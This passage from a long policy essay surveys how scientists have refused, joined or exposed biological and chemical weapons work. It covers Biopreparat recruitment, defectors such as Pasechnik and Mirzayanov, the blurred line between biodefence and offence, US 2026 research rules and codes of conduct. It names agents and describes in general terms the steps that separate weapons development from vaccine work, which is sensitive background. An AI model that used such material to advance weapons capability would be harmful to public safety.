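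### Civilian-only universities in Germany

Some German universities have a civilian clause in their rules that commits them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes only. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986, and about 70 institutions now have one, according to Goessner (2025), a critic of military research on campus. Some state laws contain similar clauses.

A university's clause against weapons research can outlast a personal pledge because it also covers people who join later, so it also restricts researchers who never agreed to it. Its effect is hard to measure, since researchers may not propose work they expect the university to reject. Arms companies and non-university institutes can do much of the work a university declines.

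Politicians had begun to remove these rules before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. North Rhine-Westphalia dropped the requirement for civilian clauses from its higher-education law in 2019. The invasion strengthened the case against the clauses, because many Germans now thought the country had to rearm. The Christian Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats called for an end to them.

Bavaria went furthest, with a law that since August 2024 has prohibited universities from restricting research to civilian uses, though no Bavarian university had such a rule. According to the state parliament's record, a speaker from the governing Christian Social Union called the clauses outdated and argued that they violated academic freedom. This argument resembles Ruina's objection to the SDI boycott. But Ruina wanted universities to leave the choice to individual researchers, while the Bavarian law also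 requires universities to work with the army if the state government decides that this is necessary for national security.

A trade union and many individuals challenged the law. In March 2026 the state's constitutional court struck down the duty to cooperate at the army's request, because only the federal government can legislate on defence, but it left the ban on civilian clauses in place. The court's *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026* (2026) explains that the ban protects individual researchers who want to let the military use their results. Only a university or faculty could argue that the ban interfered with universities' right to govern themselves, and none had joined the case. When the Bavarian government consulted the state's universities on the bill, their association, Universität Bayern, said they broadly shared its view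 of the military threat.

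## How did secret weapons programmes find their scientists?

A pledge not to work on weapons can only guide scientists who know what their work is for. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union hired many biologists for its germ-weapons programme without telling them its purpose. Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo ran smaller secret programmes. Hardly anyone is known to have refused to take part in any of them, though someone who quietly turned down a job would have left no record.

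### Biopreparat's recruits

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines and vaccines as cover for weapons research. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the whole Soviet bioweapons programme employed about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians, nearly half of them in Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate of just over 40,000 workers, 9,000 of them scientists.

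Biopreparat recruited from the best universities. Smithson interviewed more than 100 former Soviet weapons scientists and found that most had accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, such as studying how bacteria cause disease. Once they arrived, they noticed unusual security at nearby buildings, and managers told them not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Many began to suspect that they were working on weapons but did not dare to ask.

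Officials revealed the purpose of the work in stages. At the second of four clearance levels, they told scientists that it was only a defence against an aggressive American programme. At the third they admitted that it was offensive, and at the fourth they described particular weapons. Scientists signed a secrecy agreement at every level, and few learned everything their institute did. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning that the research was part of a weapons programme.

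The pay was good, and senior scientists could use special shops and holiday resorts closed to other Soviet citizens. Ken Alibek, an army doctor who became Biopreparat's deputy head, earned as much as a government minister. In *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he recalls a 1988 meeting where he and three colonels worked out how long it would take to arm missiles with anthrax. He could not remember giving a moment's thought to having sketched a plan to kill millions of people.

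Many of the scientists told interviewers that they had objected to the work but feared extreme consequences if they quit. They had an obvious reason to excuse themselves afterwards, but the KGB did spy on them constantly, many lived in closed cities that were left off maps, and no newspaper could have printed their complaints.

### Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo

Smithson estimates that Iraq's programme employed about 500 people. In the 1970s it attracted top graduates with offers of further study and travel abroad. By the mid-1980s loyalty to the ruling Ba'ath Party mattered more than ability. Some scientists sought the work because a good proposal could win research money and favour. In the early 1980s Nassir al-Hindawi, a university professor, proposed developing anthrax as a weapon, and his proposal helped to revive the programme.

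Rihab Taha, who had recently finished a doctorate in Britain, took over the biological research team in 1984. Her director reportedly told her that he wanted "applied research to put in a bomb". Early on, she ordered a survey of possible agents based on publications from SIPRI, an institute that had spent years working for a ban on such weapons. The programme later passed for agricultural research among outsiders. In 1991 Taha made her scientists sign a document stating that they would be executed if they revealed what they had done. Smithson names no one who refused to take part.

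South Africa's Project Coast had about 200 researchers, according to a commonly repeated figure. Its leaders justified it by saying that Soviet-backed Cuban troops might use chemical weapons in the war in Angola. Scientists worked for front companies that looked like private laboratories, and each knew only what their own task required. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era crimes, concluded in 1998 that only Wouter Basson, the programme's head, understood the whole of it. A few managers made large profits when the government privatised the companies. Schalk van Rensburg, a senior scientist at one of them, told the commission about threats against staff who might talk. The commission's hearings revealed fear and resentment, but no public refusal while the programme ran.

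Aum Shinrikyo's weapons scientists had joined a religion before anyone asked them to make weapons. They included Endo Seiichi, who had studied viruses at Kyoto University, and the chemist Tsuchiya Masami. Only a small circle knew about the weapons. The sect's leader, Asahara Shoko, taught that a world war was coming and that killing people could benefit their souls. His most committed followers had given up their property and lived in the sect's compounds, so they depended on him for everything. The sect's scientists got laboratories and high rank instead of salaries. Members who left risked being killed. In 1994 members killed Ochida Kotaro, a pharmacist who had left and then returned to help a sick woman escape, though he had not been refusing weapons work.

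### Why did so few people refuse?

Secrecy protected these scientists from the opinion of their colleagues. At Princeton in 1985, physicists who applied for missile-defence money knew that most of their department had pledged not to, whereas a biologist in a closed Soviet city met mainly people who did the same work. Guillemin argues in *Can Scientific Codes of Conduct Deter Bioweapons?* that such isolated communities made the work seem normal. Their members thought of themselves as patriots in wartime and dedicated government employees in peacetime, and very few ever renounced what they had done.

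Belief that the enemy was doing the same work also helped programmes recruit and keep scientists. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, at first justified the work as keeping pace with the United States, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). Alibek believed for much longer that the United States had an offensive programme. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and concluded that it had none. He left Biopreparat within months. International inspections might have convinced other Soviet scientists too.

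Ambition and money kept people in place even when they no longer believed the official reasons for the work. Pasechnik said many colleagues were cynical and saw no reason to give up a well-paid job. Igor Domaradskij, a Soviet microbiologist who worked on tularaemia, complained in his memoirs about bad management and wasted effort, which are complaints a scientist on any project might make. In March 1992, desperate for work, he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, but he said he received no reply.

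Fear mattered most in Iraq and the Soviet Union, but it can't be the whole explanation. Britain and the United States also found plenty of scientists for their germ-weapons programmes, and those scientists could resign without risking their lives.

### What did the defectors change?

A few insiders did more by revealing what they knew than anyone did by refusing to take part. Pasechnik took his post in the mid-1970s because it offered an unlimited budget and the chance to hire 400 of the best scientists, supposedly for basic research (The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*). He told Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, that he discovered the real aim from secret documents sent to him. He learned that the work broke a treaty only after he defected.

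Pasechnik tried to move his institute towards medicine, but when it developed a possible cancer drug, the authorities would not let him test it and used the compound in weapons work. According to The Times, he slipped away from his KGB minder on a business trip to France in October 1989 and went to the British embassy in Paris. Urban's account places his defection in Britain. He had to leave his family behind, and they joined him later.

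Western intelligence agencies had long suspected a Soviet programme. In 1980 American analysts had reports from four Soviet sources, including a doctor, about an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk that killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Matthew Meselson found that explanation plausible for years before he led the research that disproved it. Pasechnik could describe the programme from the inside, which made it much harder to deny.

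The British and American governments privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev. He denied everything, and the Soviet leadership then agreed to let foreign experts visit some sites. Smithson reports that staff hid evidence and memorised cover stories, and that Gorbachev ordered weapons work to resume after the visits. The visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for medical research, but Britain and the United States did not press Moscow hard enough to make it close the programme.

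Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in early 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and banned the work that April. Alibek later told Western officials that Pasechnik's revelations had led Gorbachev to end the programme. It is hard to tell how much the revelations contributed, because the Soviet economy was collapsing and budget cuts had nearly halted the work in 1991. In August 1992 the British and American foreign ministers wrote privately to Moscow that parts of the programme seemed to be continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge.

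Alibek reached the United States in 1992. He gave up a career in which he expected to become a major general, and provided the first full account of the Soviet programme, including its plans for using the weapons in war. One army scientist who questioned him dismissed his account of genetically altered germs as "sheer fantasy". Officials took him more seriously after a veteran of the old American programme joined the interviews. Serguei Popov, another Soviet weapons scientist, said that American intelligence did not question him until eight years after he arrived.

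Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at a weapons institute in Moscow, spoke out while still living in Russia. His job was to check whether traces of secret chemicals were escaping from the institute. In October 1991 he wrote in a Moscow newspaper that the country was still developing chemical weapons while negotiating to ban them, and he lost his job. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a fuller account of a new group of very powerful nerve agents, now known as novichoks. The security service arrested Mirzayanov the following month, and his closed trial for revealing state secrets began in early 1994. Prosecutors dropped the case that March after protests at home and abroad, and he later moved to the United States.

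His disclosures had little effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its lists of chemicals for inspectors to monitor did not include novichoks. Leaked cables show that in 2009 the State Department told American diplomats to avoid discussing his memoir. The treaty's members added novichoks to the lists only in 2019, after someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, England.

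Exposure therefore has a better record than refusal, but it depended on governments acting on what they learned, and they often preferred not to embarrass a negotiating partner. Exposure also didn't end suspicion of Russia. Smithson cites American reports from 2020 and 2025 that assert Russia has kept an offensive programme and is modernising old weapons sites.

### Rotblat's plan for citizens to report violations

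Joseph Rotblat had to keep his reasons for leaving Los Alamos secret. In Rotblat (1993), *Societal Verification*, he argued that inspectors alone could not make a world without nuclear weapons safe, because even a few hidden bombs would be dangerous. He therefore proposed that a disarmament treaty require every member to pass a law giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international authority, so that revealing a secret weapons programme would no longer be treason.

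He also wanted scientists to set up watchdog groups that would keep a register of people with relevant skills and notice when someone changed jobs, stopped publishing or began hiring more staff than a project seemed to need. Georgy Flerov had found signs of the American bomb project in much this way in 1942. Popov later took the few poor papers his former Soviet colleagues published as a sign that the old secrecy had returned.

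Rotblat used a 1958 opinion poll in six countries as evidence that people would report secret work on nuclear weapons. At least half of those interviewed in each country said they would. Across the survey, 84 per cent of scientists and engineers were willing, compared with 69 per cent of other people. But telling a pollster this is much easier than reporting an employer, and all six countries were democracies.

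Rotblat recognised that his plan would work less well under a dictatorship, but he argued that a few reports would be enough to start an investigation, and that a country such as Iraq would have to accept international monitoring offices if it joined the treaty. This doesn't solve the problem, because an informant still has to reach the office and survive. Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995 and revealed some of the programmes' secrets. He went home the following February and was dead within days. Pasechnik and Alibek could speak safely only because they had left their country.

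Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American government claimed that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories. The claim depended on a single Iraqi defector, and investigators found no such laboratories after the war. Rotblat proposed ignoring anonymous reports and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. Those rules would reduce hoaxes but also silence frightened people who had something true to report.

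Informants may be punished severely even in a democracy. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison, and Israel kept the weapons. The Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, a proposed treaty that no nuclear power has adopted, would protect informants and give them a right to asylum, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Protecting Whistleblowers*.

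### Could a programme replace the experts it lost?

A weapons programme may struggle to replace its experts even when there are many trained biologists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, studied how hard it is to pass on the knowledge needed for germ weapons. Living microbes change and react to small differences in handling. Written instructions leave out much of what an experienced scientist does, so newcomers often have to learn by working beside one. They also need colleagues with other skills and a manager who can coordinate the work.

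Secrecy makes all of this harder. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) discusses her later book on the same subject. Soviet institutes could not easily share their advances, and their staff sometimes falsified results. Iraq replaced skilled scientists with loyal ones. Aum lost practical know-how when it moved its germ-weapons work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention. She defines a biological weapon as one that could cause mass casualties, and by that definition Iraq, South Africa and Aum all failed to make one.

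Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was so bad. He also points out that Project Coast did make poisons for assassinations, which was its main task. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that some Soviet institute directors and politicians found ways around the system. If so, a programme could suffer badly if it lost the few managers who made it work. But the Soviet Union had dozens of other sites when Pasechnik left, and the programme continued. A small team like Iraq's would probably have been more vulnerable. None of these cases, though, shows a programme stalling because an expert refused.

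Alibek disagreed, and warned in his memoir that germ weapons were cheap and easy to make. He had spent his career in a huge programme with decades of experience, so he may have underestimated how hard it would be for beginners. Technology could also make the work easier. In a podcast described by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that AI did not remove the difficulty, because new tools require new expertise. AI has improved so much since then that researchers need to test this again.

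Her findings also suggest that the Biological Weapons Convention restrained programmes that scientists did not refuse to join. It forced them to work in secret, which made research slower, more expensive and less reliable. The Soviet Union still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax.

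## Does biodefence let scientists do weapons work without breaking a pledge?

Soviet officials told many of Biopreparat's scientists that they were defending their country against American germ weapons. The story was believable because the Biological Weapons Convention permits biodefence (research meant to protect people against biological attack), and the early stages of that research look much like the early stages of making a weapon. In any country, a biologist who has pledged not to "engage knowingly" in weapons research can join a biodefence project in good faith, and colleagues outside it usually can't tell whether the work breaks the pledge.

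### What Article I allows

Article I of the convention bans germs and toxins unless a preventive, protective or other peaceful purpose justifies their type and quantity. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Both bans depend on what the material or device is for. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) defend this approach in *The INTENT Framework*, arguing that a definition based on intent can adapt to new technology.

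Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not mention research. A British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing the forbidden weapons, and an earlier British paper proposed letting civilian health authorities see any work that might arouse suspicion. The American and Soviet diplomats who drafted the final text left research out, according to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. Nixon's 1969 order had also confined the American programme to defence while allowing research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where defenders needed it.

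The same history describes an experiment at Vector, a Soviet virus institute in Siberia. Scientists there put genes from a virus that causes brain inflammation into vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Ken Alibek said the purpose was to learn how to combine the brain virus with smallpox in a weapon. Vector's officials said they wanted a better vaccine. American army scientists were also using vaccinia to develop vaccines, and one lectured on his work near Novosibirsk to an audience that included Vector staff. Someone doing the experiment could reasonably have believed either explanation.

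Outsiders can also wrongly suspect a laboratory of weapons work. In 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, accused German army researchers of offensive work because they had antibiotic-resistant tularaemia bacteria. The resistance genes were ordinary laboratory markers, already present when a Swedish laboratory supplied the bacteria.

In 1970, a researcher at SIPRI looked for features that would separate offensive research from defensive. He concluded that people judged an experiment largely by what they already knew or suspected about the national programme behind it. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) likewise found that nobody could draw the line between the two in advance or confirm it from a distance.

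### The dispute over defensive research in the 1980s

American military spending on biological warfare research rose fivefold between 1981 and 1987, according to the Nobel-winning biologist George Wald. In *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?*, he objected that officials called this work defensive when "defense and offense go hand in hand". He argued that no country would release a deadly disease without first immunising its own people. He was right that a vaccine programme does not prove peaceful intentions, but a country that only feared an attack would want vaccines too, so his argument could not show what the United States was planning.

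Richard Falk, an international law specialist, complained in 1984 that only intent separated biodefence from weapons research, and that this both invited abuse and hid it. Tom Dashiell, a Pentagon official who had worked at Fort Detrick, replied that a better definition would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write.

That year, the army asked to build a high-security chamber at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah for testing germs in the air. Senator James Sasser worried that it could be used to test and produce weapons. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, answered that the army had to test its protective equipment against known or suspected Soviet biological agents. The Senate rejected the chamber, mainly over safety. When the army revived the plan in 1988, witnesses at a congressional hearing agreed that the main difference between permitted and forbidden research was the researcher's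 intention.

The writer Charles Piller and the biologist Keith Yamamoto examined summaries of 329 studies that the Pentagon had funded between 1980 and 1986, and picked out 86 that seemed most clearly offensive. They thought 51 of these could help produce new agents and 23 could help defeat vaccines. But they did not explain their criteria well enough for others to repeat the exercise, and a defender of the research could answer that anyone designing a vaccine has to know what might defeat it.

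Colonel David Huxsoll, who had directed the army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, told Congress in 1989 that vaccine and weapons research use very similar basic laboratory techniques but diverge later. Vaccine developers weaken or kill a germ, while weapons developers make it more virulent, grow far more of it than a vaccine needs, and work out how to keep it stable and spread it. Huxsoll said the convention clearly prohibited those later steps. Scientists could check their own work against his account, but American agencies soon took some of those steps in the name of defence.

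### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret projects. In one, Clear Vision, the CIA set out in 1997 to learn how well a small Soviet germ bomb would work. Its spies failed to obtain one, so the agency had a model built and tested at Battelle, a military contractor. The model had no fuse and released harmless substitutes for germs.

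For Project Bacchus, Pentagon experts built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts anyone could buy. They wanted to see whether a terrorist or hostile state could do the same without being noticed. They too used a harmless substitute.

Project Jefferson involved real anthrax. In 1997, Russian scientists reported that they had added genes from a food-poisoning bacterium to anthrax and that the new strain overcame Russia's vaccine in hamsters. Russia promised the Americans a sample but never sent it. The Pentagon's intelligence agency then planned to have Battelle recreate the strain to find out whether it would also overcome the vaccine given to American soldiers.

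The legal dispute within the government was mostly about the bomb. CIA lawyers argued that the project was lawful because its purpose was defensive, and intelligence officials stressed that the model could not have worked as a weapon. A review led by a White House lawyer reached the same conclusion. But one official said that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb," and a State Department official argued after the tests that the ban on developing weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it.

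The critics have a reasonable case, because Article I includes an exception for protective purposes in its ban on germs and toxins but not in its ban on weapons. The CIA's defenders could reply that a device built to take measurements was not designed for hostile purposes. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation", according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*.

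Jefferson was easier to defend legally, because a small amount of anthrax for testing a vaccine has an obvious protective use. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to “The Invisible Enemy”* reported that the two Pentagon projects were permissible as defensive research, though many experts thought the secret experiments broke the spirit of the convention. Alexander Gorbovsky, a Russian official, disagreed about the anthrax, saying that countries could develop vaccines but that a new strain would violate the ban (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001)). Russian scientists had already made the strain and said their experiments were peaceful.

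Jefferson therefore passed the purpose test most easily, even though it was the only one of the three projects that would create a more dangerous germ. A microbiologist deciding whether to take part might well have found it the most troubling.

Secrecy made all three projects harder to judge. The Pentagon did not tell the White House about the germ factory, and the United States left the projects out of the annual reports that members of the convention exchange. James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the convention, told Miller and colleagues that the research was "foolish, but not illegal" and that scientists and the public should have been able to examine it.

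Foreign governments said little in public, partly because the attacks of 11 September came a week later. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for other countries to pass off questionable work as biodefence. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* concludes that such projects make biological attacks more likely, because they weaken the international norm against causing disease deliberately. This is plausible but hard to test, since governments seldom reveal why they start weapons programmes.

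### The microbiologists' letter of 2005

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The federal government was then spending $414 million a year on civilian biodefence. By 2004 it was asking for about $7.6 billion, according to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*, and the money had drawn in thousands of academic scientists.

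On 4 March 2005 more than 750 microbiologists published an open letter in *Science* to Elias Zerhouni, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised it. The signers argued that money was being diverted from more important subjects to research on a few possible weapons agents. By their figures, grants for research on model microbes unrelated to biodefence had fallen by 41 per cent since 2001 (UCSF, 2005). Another 77 scientists employed by NIH joined the protest, and Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers (Miller, in *NIH scientists criticize agency*).

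In *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), NIAID, the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, rejected the figures used by the letter's signers. It pointed out that they had counted grants from only four review panels, though 30 handled its grants on the basic biology of bacteria. They had also compared a five-year period with one eight months shorter. The institute's budget for everything except biodefence had grown by more than half since 2000. It made 3,376 research project grants outside biodefence in 2004, slightly more than in 2001, while its biodefence grants rose from 95 to 741.

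This was a strong answer to the claim that biodefence had shrunk the rest of the institute's research, but a weaker answer to the signers' narrower concern, because the total can grow while work on ordinary laboratory bacteria declines.

Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, also said that the biodefence money was new and that, if NIH had not spent it, other departments would have done so without the usual scientific review (California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). Scientists have often justified joining a weapons programme by arguing that someone else would do the work if they refused. Fauci's version of this argument was more persuasive than most because the work was going to NIH's academic researchers rather than to a secret laboratory.

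The signers of the 2005 letter objected to the government's priorities, but they did not accuse colleagues of preparing weapons or promise to refuse biodefence grants. The physicists who boycotted missile-defence money in the 1980s rejected the programme's whole purpose, but few microbiologists would reject work on vaccines and antibiotics. The new biodefence money also paid for research on tuberculosis, salmonella and influenza, so a boycott would have harmed work that the signers wanted.

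### American rules since 2025

The United States has moved towards judging experiments by their results. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes germs more harmful. The main worry, especially after the covid pandemic, was a laboratory accident rather than a weapons programme. The White House then missed its deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the rules, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

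The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* finally appeared on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a germ more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment or overcome a vaccine, and recreating an extinct one. The rules apply to government laboratories as well as universities.

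Researchers have to state in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban. A single independent body reviews doubtful cases, normally within 90 days, and can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers have declared safe. Institutions and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Under these rules, good intentions do not excuse a banned result. Read literally, the rules would probably stop Project Jefferson, which aimed to recreate anthrax that might defeat a vaccine. They would probably not affect Clear Vision or Bacchus, which both used harmless substitutes. The policy does still consider purpose in places. It permits work on medical defences against biological weapons, says their benefits should count when weighing the risks, and offers faster review for research that is "critical to national security".

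Scientists disagree about whether the ban is too broad. Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported that officials had suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency had its own detailed requirements. The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance.

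### How could a scientist tell protection from preparation?

Openness would help most with outsiders' suspicion. If a laboratory publishes its aims, funders and results, other scientists can ask why a vaccine project needs so much anthrax. But openness also carries risks. Opponents of inspections in 2001 feared that they would show enemies where American defences were weak. In 2002 the government withdrew old weapons reports that explained how to produce dangerous germs, which it should never have released. A laboratory could keep such details secret and still disclose that a project exists, what it is for and who approved it.

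Even this may not satisfy a hostile government. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of breaking the convention, and its members held a formal meeting but could not agree on whether the charges had merit (Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022)).

Outside review matters more to scientists inside a secret project, who can't ask colleagues elsewhere for advice. In the 1990s the agencies' own lawyers cleared much of the work. The new American review body is an improvement because it must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But its public reports can leave out anything that might compromise national security, so they may omit the projects that most need explaining.

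Limits on particular experiments are the most useful to a scientist deciding whether to refuse. Scientists may not know their employer's intentions, but they usually know whether they are making a germ more virulent or testing how to spread it. A pledge based on Huxsoll's list would therefore be much easier to keep than a promise about purpose. In 1993 American military intelligence drew up a longer list of warning signs, including equipment for filling weapons, raw materials that don't match a plant's output, and tests meant to kill animals rather than protect them. Some of its other signs, such as air filters and decontamination showers, would be found in any laboratory that handles dangerous germs safely.

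Such limits would sometimes block useful defensive work. Without Project Jefferson, the Pentagon might not have learned whether its vaccine worked against the Russian strain. An exception for cases like this would need approval from people outside the agency that wanted the experiment, because otherwise any programme could claim it.

The army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick had decided against recreating the Russian anthrax because the work might break the convention, according to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*. The Pentagon planned to have Battelle do the work and gave final approval in October 2001.

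## Do codes of conduct change what scientists do?

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention turned to codes of conduct for scientists after their plan for inspections failed. According to Tianjin University, the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in July 2001, arguing that it could harm American security and business, and the negotiations stopped. That November, President George W. Bush proposed other measures, including a code of ethics for biologists. In 2002 the members agreed to hold annual meetings on a few less divisive subjects, and they discussed codes in 2005.

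*Towards an Aspirational (Ethical) Code under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Dando, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2021) quotes a warning that Australia gave at the 2005 meeting. Australian officials had found that many scientists in dual-use fields never considered that their work might help a weapons programme. They thought a code would not change attitudes much unless scientists were taught about it.

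The governments did not write a code, but the InterAcademy Panel, a global network of science academies, published a *Statement on Biosecurity* the same year. By 2008, 68 national academies had endorsed it. Under the statement, scientists should report violations of the convention and "refuse to undertake research that has only harmful consequences for humankind". The word "only" makes the duty to refuse very narrow, because almost any experiment on a dangerous germ might also help someone make a vaccine.

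The sociologist Brian Rappert divides codes into three types, which the National Research Council also uses. Aspirational codes set out ideals, advisory codes suggest how to act, and enforceable codes belong to a professional or legal system that can punish people who break them. The academies' statement was aspirational. The Dutch academy turned it into a more detailed national code in 2007, but Dando and colleagues found that few others followed, probably because getting biologists involved takes enormous effort.

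### The Tianjin guidelines

China proposed a model code for biologists in 2015 and developed it with Pakistan over the next few years. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) describes how it became an international text. In 2021 Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the academies' network, now called the InterAcademy Partnership, drafted a new version with support from the Chinese foreign ministry and the US State Department. More than 20 scientists from 16 countries discussed the draft in two online workshops, and the network endorsed the final text that July.

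China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022) reproduces the guidelines' ten principles in full. Under these principles, scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, obey the law (including the ban on biological weapons), guard against misuse of their data and equipment, and protect the people and animals they study. They should also manage risks at every stage of a project, keep staff trained in ethics, weigh benefits against harms when they publish, and discuss their work openly with the public. Institutions should watch for possible misuse, and scientists should cooperate across borders.

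The Tianjin guidelines cover more topics than the academies' 2005 statement, but they leave out its two most demanding parts. They include no duty to refuse any kind of research or to report a violation.

Governments have still not endorsed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. In April 2022 China, Pakistan and Brazil asked the next review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention to do so, and Cicero, Yuan and colleagues (2022) made the same case in *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The conference ended that December without endorsing them. The convention's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that members "welcome" the guidelines as one useful model for voluntary use.

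By the working group's session in August 2026, the proposed sentence on the guidelines used the verb "acknowledge". CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran preferred "take note", while China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The United States, which had supported the drafting of the guidelines five years earlier, proposed deleting the sentence. Delegates adopted only a procedural report and left the final text for a session due to start on 7 December.

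### Chemists and protein designers

Chemists wrote their code of conduct under a treaty that already had inspectors. In December 2014, Germany's ambassador to the OPCW proposed something like a Hippocratic oath for chemists. Experts from 24 countries then drew up the Hague Ethical Guidelines, using 142 existing codes (OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines 2nd Workshop Report*). In 2016 the American Chemical Society, which had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, brought together 30 scientists to write a global code based partly on the Hague text.

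According to the OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines*, chemists should know that chemicals can serve as weapons, protect materials and equipment from theft, and report any misuse to the relevant authorities. They can report it to the national authority that each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must set up. The guidelines also make supervisors responsible for what their staff do with chemicals. It is hard to tell what the guidelines have added, because governments had nearly finished destroying their declared stockpiles before the guidelines appeared.

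In 2024 a group of scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments. AI can help create new medicines and vaccines, but someone might also use it to design a toxin. More than 170 research team leaders signed, including David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that year for protein design. They promised to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm", according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). They signed as individuals, so the promise does not bind their universities or companies.

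The signers also agreed to report worrying research practices and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences (Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*). A protein designed on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, which usually means ordering DNA. Like the physicists' promise about missile-defence money, the promise about suppliers is easy to check, because purchases leave records. But nobody routinely checks those records, and most large suppliers already screened orders, so the promise may have changed few purchases.

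| Code | Duty to refuse | Duty to report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academies' statement, 2005 | Research with only harmful consequences | Violations of the BWC | None |
| Hague guidelines, 2015 | None | Any misuse of chemistry | None |
| Tianjin guidelines, 2021 | None | None | None |
| Protein designers' commitments, 2024 | Research likely to cause overall harm | Worrying research practices | None |

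Some developers of AI tools for biology take precautions. According to the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, an online list of such measures, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs consulted experts and tested for dual-use risks when they developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. But the research group Epoch AI found in early 2025 that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. This doesn't prove that the signers broke their word, because many of the tools were older than the commitments, and the signers had promised to restrict access only where they found serious unresolved risks.

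### What life scientists know and do

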